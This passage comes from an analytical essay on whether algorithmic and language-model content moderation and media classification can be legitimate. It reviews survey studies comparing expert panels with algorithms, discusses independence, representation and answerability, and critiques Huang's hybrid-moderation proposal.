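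Participants answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total score between 5 and 25. The questions covered satisfaction with the decision, trust, fairness, whether Facebook should keep using the decider, and whether the decider should have the authority to decide. At the end, participants compared the four deciders directly.

| Decider | Score relative to the algorithm | Named most trustworthy | Named most impartial |
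|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.81 | 41% | 28% |
| Paid contractor | +0.78 | 14% | 9% |
| Jury of users | +0.13 | 28% | 18% |
| Algorithm | 0 | 30% | 51% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people named more than one decider. The only statistically significant differences in scores were the panel's leads over the algorithm and the jury. The jury had the same size as the panel and also discussed cases and decided unanimously, so expertise seems to explain the panel's higher score. But the panel led the algorithm by only about a third of a point per question, and with so few participants, the true gap in total score could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3 points.

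Whether people agreed with the outcome mattered much more than who decided it. Going from the bottom to the top of the five-point agreement scale raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the panel's lead over the algorithm. The outcomes were random, so better decisions by the experts can't explain why people agreed with them more.

Part of that effect comes from the measure itself, because one of its five questions asks whether people are satisfied with the decision. The published results for the other four questions imply that agreement made a difference of about 4.9 points out of a possible 16, still about three times the panel's lead of about 1.5 points.

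Participants also distinguished impartiality from trustworthiness. Although 51% named the algorithm most impartial, 34% named it least trustworthy, and half of those who gave a reason said it lacked human understanding. The distinction is reasonable, since a coin toss is impartial but a bad way to decide whether a post is hate speech.

The survey sample was small, recruited online, and better educated than the US population. The posts were unusually divisive, so the results may not apply to ordinary ones. The short descriptions also make the experts look better than they are, since members of real panels sometimes disagree, as those on Australia's Review Board did over the videos of real killings. The algorithm in the survey resembles an older classifier, not a language model that can explain its decisions.

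### Whether the gap has moved

A much larger survey, *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025), found the same ranking. In the summer of 2023, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether posts are "harmfully misleading". Each person rated 20 imaginary panels and had to assume that they disagreed with the panel's decision. This tests legitimacy well because people rarely question the authority of someone who has just agreed with them.

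Subject experts scored 4.17 for legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 7. A computer algorithm scored 2.97, only about 0.2 points more than a coin flip.

That gap is 20% of the scale's range, compared with 9% in the earlier experiment. The difference may be due to how the surveys were designed, since one showed people specific posts and random outcomes, while the other described panels in the abstract and told everyone to assume disagreement.

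The survey also suggests that ordinary people can earn as much acceptance as experts. A jury of three randomly selected users scored about one point less than the experts. A nationally representative jury of 30, whose members had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed each post, scored 4.21. Increasing a jury from 30 to 3,000 people brought no further benefit. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the reverse, so a platform can't assume appointing experts will satisfy everyone.

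Who decides may matter less elsewhere. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* describes an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. It made little difference whether an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society organisation had decided, but agreement with the outcome again mattered most. Algorithmic decisions that users could contest received the highest ratings when users agreed with them, but ratings dropped significantly when they didn't.

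The difficulty of the case matters too. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment in which nearly 400 people on a simulated social network saw a human, an AI or an unnamed moderator deal with a harassing comment. They questioned the AI more than the others only when the comment was ambiguous.

The most recent study, *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026), measured agreement rather than acceptance. It analysed how 863 registered users judged ten real comments from AOL's news pages without knowing what anyone else had decided. The users agreed with the site's AI system 65% of the time and with its professional moderators 54% of the time. Since people accept deciders they agree with, this could suggest that the AI would seem more legitimate than the moderators.

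The result mostly reflects leniency, though. Users wanted to keep 66% of the comments, so a program that published everything would have agreed with them slightly more often than the AI did. The AI favoured publishing seven of the ten comments, and the professionals published five. The company that supplied the moderation system also ran the survey, which covered only ten comments. Barnoy warns against treating the agreement as evidence that the AI is more legitimate. People who read and write comments aren't always the people whom the comments attack, so a moderator could please the first group by neglecting the second.

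Research on courts mostly favours people, but it isn't unanimous:

- *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study that found a general aversion to AI judges, though members of racial and ethnic minorities were more approving.
- *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* found that judges who relied on their own expertise seemed more legitimate than judges who used AI. It tested human judges with AI help, not AI judges.
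- *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reviews conflicting results. In one experiment people rated a human judge's procedure fairer than a robot's, while in another 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions more useful than experts' in important judicial matters.

None of these studies repeats the same questions over several years, so they can't show a trend. The American evidence gives no sign that the gap between experts and software has closed. A useful test would repeat the 2022 experiment with a current language model and show participants the model's actual reasons alongside a board's.

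### The argument that a classifier cannot have authority

Even if everybody accepted classifiers, a critic could argue that they have no right to decide:

1. Legitimate authority over what people may say or watch requires independence from those with a stake in the decision, representation of the public, and somebody who answers for the result.
2. A classifier has no independence, represents nobody and can't answer for anything.
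3. Therefore a classifier has no legitimate authority over what people may say or watch.

Much of what classification boards do doesn't require a public mandate, because most ratings are advice. Common Sense Media, for example, recommends ages for films without a mandate, and parents can ignore its recommendations.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a different test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Very roughly, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a father who wants to avoid frightening his six-year-old does well to follow a classifier that predicts frightening scenes better than he can, no matter who built it.

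That defence is weaker for bans and legal age limits. These also bind adults who have considered the matter and disagree, and who may reasonably ask what right anyone has to overrule them. Accuracy doesn't fully answer that question. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same experimental cases as a group of human judges and followed the law more accurately than they did. *Judge AI* concludes that whether this made the model a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is. Someone who thinks judges should sometimes soften a harsh rule could prefer the human judges even though they followed the law less accurately.

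#### Independence

Several established boards would fail a strict test of independence. The American film industry runs CARA and dominates its appeals board. The BBFC gets its income from the fees it charges distributors. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022.

Companies that fund their regulator don't always control it. A distributor that wants to sell a film on disc in Britain can't choose a more lenient board, so the BBFC has little reason to please it. Streaming services have more influence because they are freer to do without BBFC ratings. Meta can't easily punish the Oversight Board for a single ruling by taking money back from the trust that funds it, and the board overturned the company in most of its early cases. But Meta can decide how much to add when the money runs low.

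Independence is a matter of degree, and it can be judged by who is able to change a decision they dislike. Software can't be bribed or swayed by career concerns, but its operator can quickly rewrite the policy because an advertiser has complained. An Australian minister who dislikes a board's rating can ask for a review but can't dictate the result.

An operator could give software some of the same protection by publishing the policy, fixing the model version, and letting an outside body approve any change. Australia does part of this by requiring the minister to approve rating tools.

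A company that replaces staff with software still has its own interests. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society, and identified serious conflicts between companies' incentives and the public interest, including chronic underinvestment in users' safety. Those conflicts arose in systems that employ many human moderators, and a company that won't pay for enough people may also not pay to test a classifier properly.

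#### Representation

Australian law requires the Classification Board's membership to be broadly representative of the community, but a small board can't include every group. If a lottery had picked the 13 people who served in 2024, the chance of missing a group that makes up 3% of the population would have been two in three. A random panel of three would miss it 91% of the time. The government can make the board less likely to miss such a group by choosing members deliberately, but this doesn't solve the problem for panels, because only a few members rate each film.

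Software can draw on far more people. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, describes one method. A model is trained on posts labelled by thousands of people and learns to predict how each person would label a new one. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, with at least three Black members. The software picks labellers who fit, predicts their votes and combines them. When people who worked in moderation chose their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

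The choice of jury can decide a case. Suppose 80% of disabled labellers would remove a joke about wheelchairs, compared with 20% of other labellers. A jury of 12 with two disabled members would produce 3.6 votes for removal on average, so the joke would usually stay up. With eight disabled members, the average would be 7.2, and the joke would usually come down. Training an ordinary classifier on majority labels involves a similar but hidden choice, because the largest group of labellers gets the most weight. Jury learning makes the choice visible, but someone still has to justify it.

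The simulated jurors also never see the post, and they can't hear the author's explanation, persuade one another or object to the question. The lack of discussion is a loss, at least in the public's view, because the 2023 survey found that discussion made most panels more acceptable. One person also can't speak for everyone who shares a characteristic with them, since disabled people, for example, disagree with one another about jokes.

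A board has a similar weakness. The members of Australia's board may resemble part of the public, but the public didn't choose them. Their claim to represent the public depends partly on having been appointed by a government that voters can remove.

#### Answerability

A model can't resign, apologise or lose its job, but the institution that uses it can answer for it, much as a newspaper answers for what it prints. The judge in the humanities grants case took that view when the American government tried to blame ChatGPT.

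An institution that accepts blame for a mistake also has to find out what went wrong and correct it. With a rating tool, it can look up the rule and the answers that produced a rating, but this is much harder with a language model. In *Bending the Rules* (2026), Keydar and colleagues describe such systems as working through "rules by the millions", vast networks of tiny rules that are beyond ordinary oversight. An official can take responsibility for a model's decision without knowing which of those rules produced it.

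A board can question a panellist about a rating, even though it can't inspect the rules in the panellist's head any more than it could inspect a model's. A panellist's mistake also affects only the few hundred titles that person rates, while a model's mistake may affect every similar post on a platform. The institution can partly make up for this with random audits and experiments on the model, and by keeping the power to replace it.

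There are also too many ratings for a director to answer honestly for each one. If one director had to approve all of the IARC tool's nearly 400,000 ratings a year, working eight hours a day for 250 days, each rating would get about 18 seconds. The director can still answer for how well the system works as a whole.

A classifier's lack of authority does not by itself make its use illegitimate. Boards use written guidelines every day, and those have no authority of their own either. An institution that has authority can use a classifier as long as it chooses the policy and can discover and reverse errors. The critic's objection does apply to an institution that still has the legal power to do these things but no longer has the staff or knowledge to do them.

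### Huang's proposal to judge models by legitimacy

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers should judge a language model by what it contributes to the legitimacy of the whole moderation system, and that accuracy is only part of that contribution.

One of Huang's reasons is that measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, and people reasonably disagree about some cases. The US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, and 26 of them had dissents, though the court picks difficult cases. Another reason is that a high average accuracy can hide errors that fall unfairly on some groups. A system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be troubling if most of its errors affected gay people or racial minorities.

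Huang separates easy cases from hard ones. A case is hard if the facts or context are unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. For example, "William is such a Cheesehead" may be an affectionate remark about a fan of the Green Bay Packers American football team or an old insult for a Dutchman. When Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, its rule against child nudity conflicted with the value of historical evidence.

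Easy cases need accurate, fast and transparent decisions. Hard cases need good reasons and a chance for the people affected to take part. Huang rates four kinds of moderator on these measures, but leaves out transparency because it depends on the operator's policy:

| Moderator | Accuracy (easy cases) | Speed (easy cases) | Reasons (hard cases) | Participation (hard cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
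| Older classifiers | high | superior | low | low |
| Language models | high | high | medium | high |
| Ordinary human moderators | high | medium | medium | high |
| Experts | superior | low | superior | medium |

These ratings, which are informed judgements rather than measurements, lead to a division of labour. Older classifiers handle clear categories such as copyright violations. Language models review more contentious categories and pass uncertain cases to people. The models also draft explanations, give the human reviewers background information and discuss results with users. Experts handle the most important cases and those in which users are still dissatisfied.

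*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, adopts the same split and reserves human effort for cases that need subjective judgement. Huang argues against using language models for easy posts partly because they are slow and expensive. That objection matters less as the models improve, but the point about reasonable disagreement doesn't depend on the technology.

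The plan relies heavily on sorting the cases correctly. Suppose 2% of a million posts are hard, and the model correctly flags 80% of those but also flags 5% of the easy ones. People would receive 65,000 posts, three quarters of them easy. The software would quickly decide the other 4,000 hard posts as though they were easy, without the careful review they needed. Huang acknowledges that models tend to be overconfident and that their uncertainty doesn't reliably match human disagreement.

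A more serious problem is the suggestion that a person should decide a hard case and a model should then write the justification. The model may write a persuasive argument that played no part in the decision. If users find it convincing, they will see the decision as more legitimate, even though it is no better justified than before. A platform that judged its models by users' acceptance would have a reason to train them to be persuasive. Huang's proposal doesn't endorse this, since it requires explanations to have substance and warns that convincing ones can mislead, but a platform can measure persuasion much more easily than substance.

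The survey evidence also counts against Huang's claim that the losing side in a hard case will accept the decision mainly because of how the platform reached it. Pan and colleagues chose posts that divided people, and the outcome still mattered far more than who made the decision. They didn't test giving reasons or letting people participate, which might do more to increase acceptance. But in Indonesia and Pakistan, the chance to contest an algorithm's decision didn't lead users to accept outcomes they disliked.

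Australian film classification already roughly divides the work between tools and the board, since distributors take many borderline titles to the board. But the distributor decides which titles are borderline, and it may prefer a tool's lenient rating. The tool could instead send titles it rates with low confidence straight to the board, but that would work only if those tended to be the titles the board also finds hard to classify.
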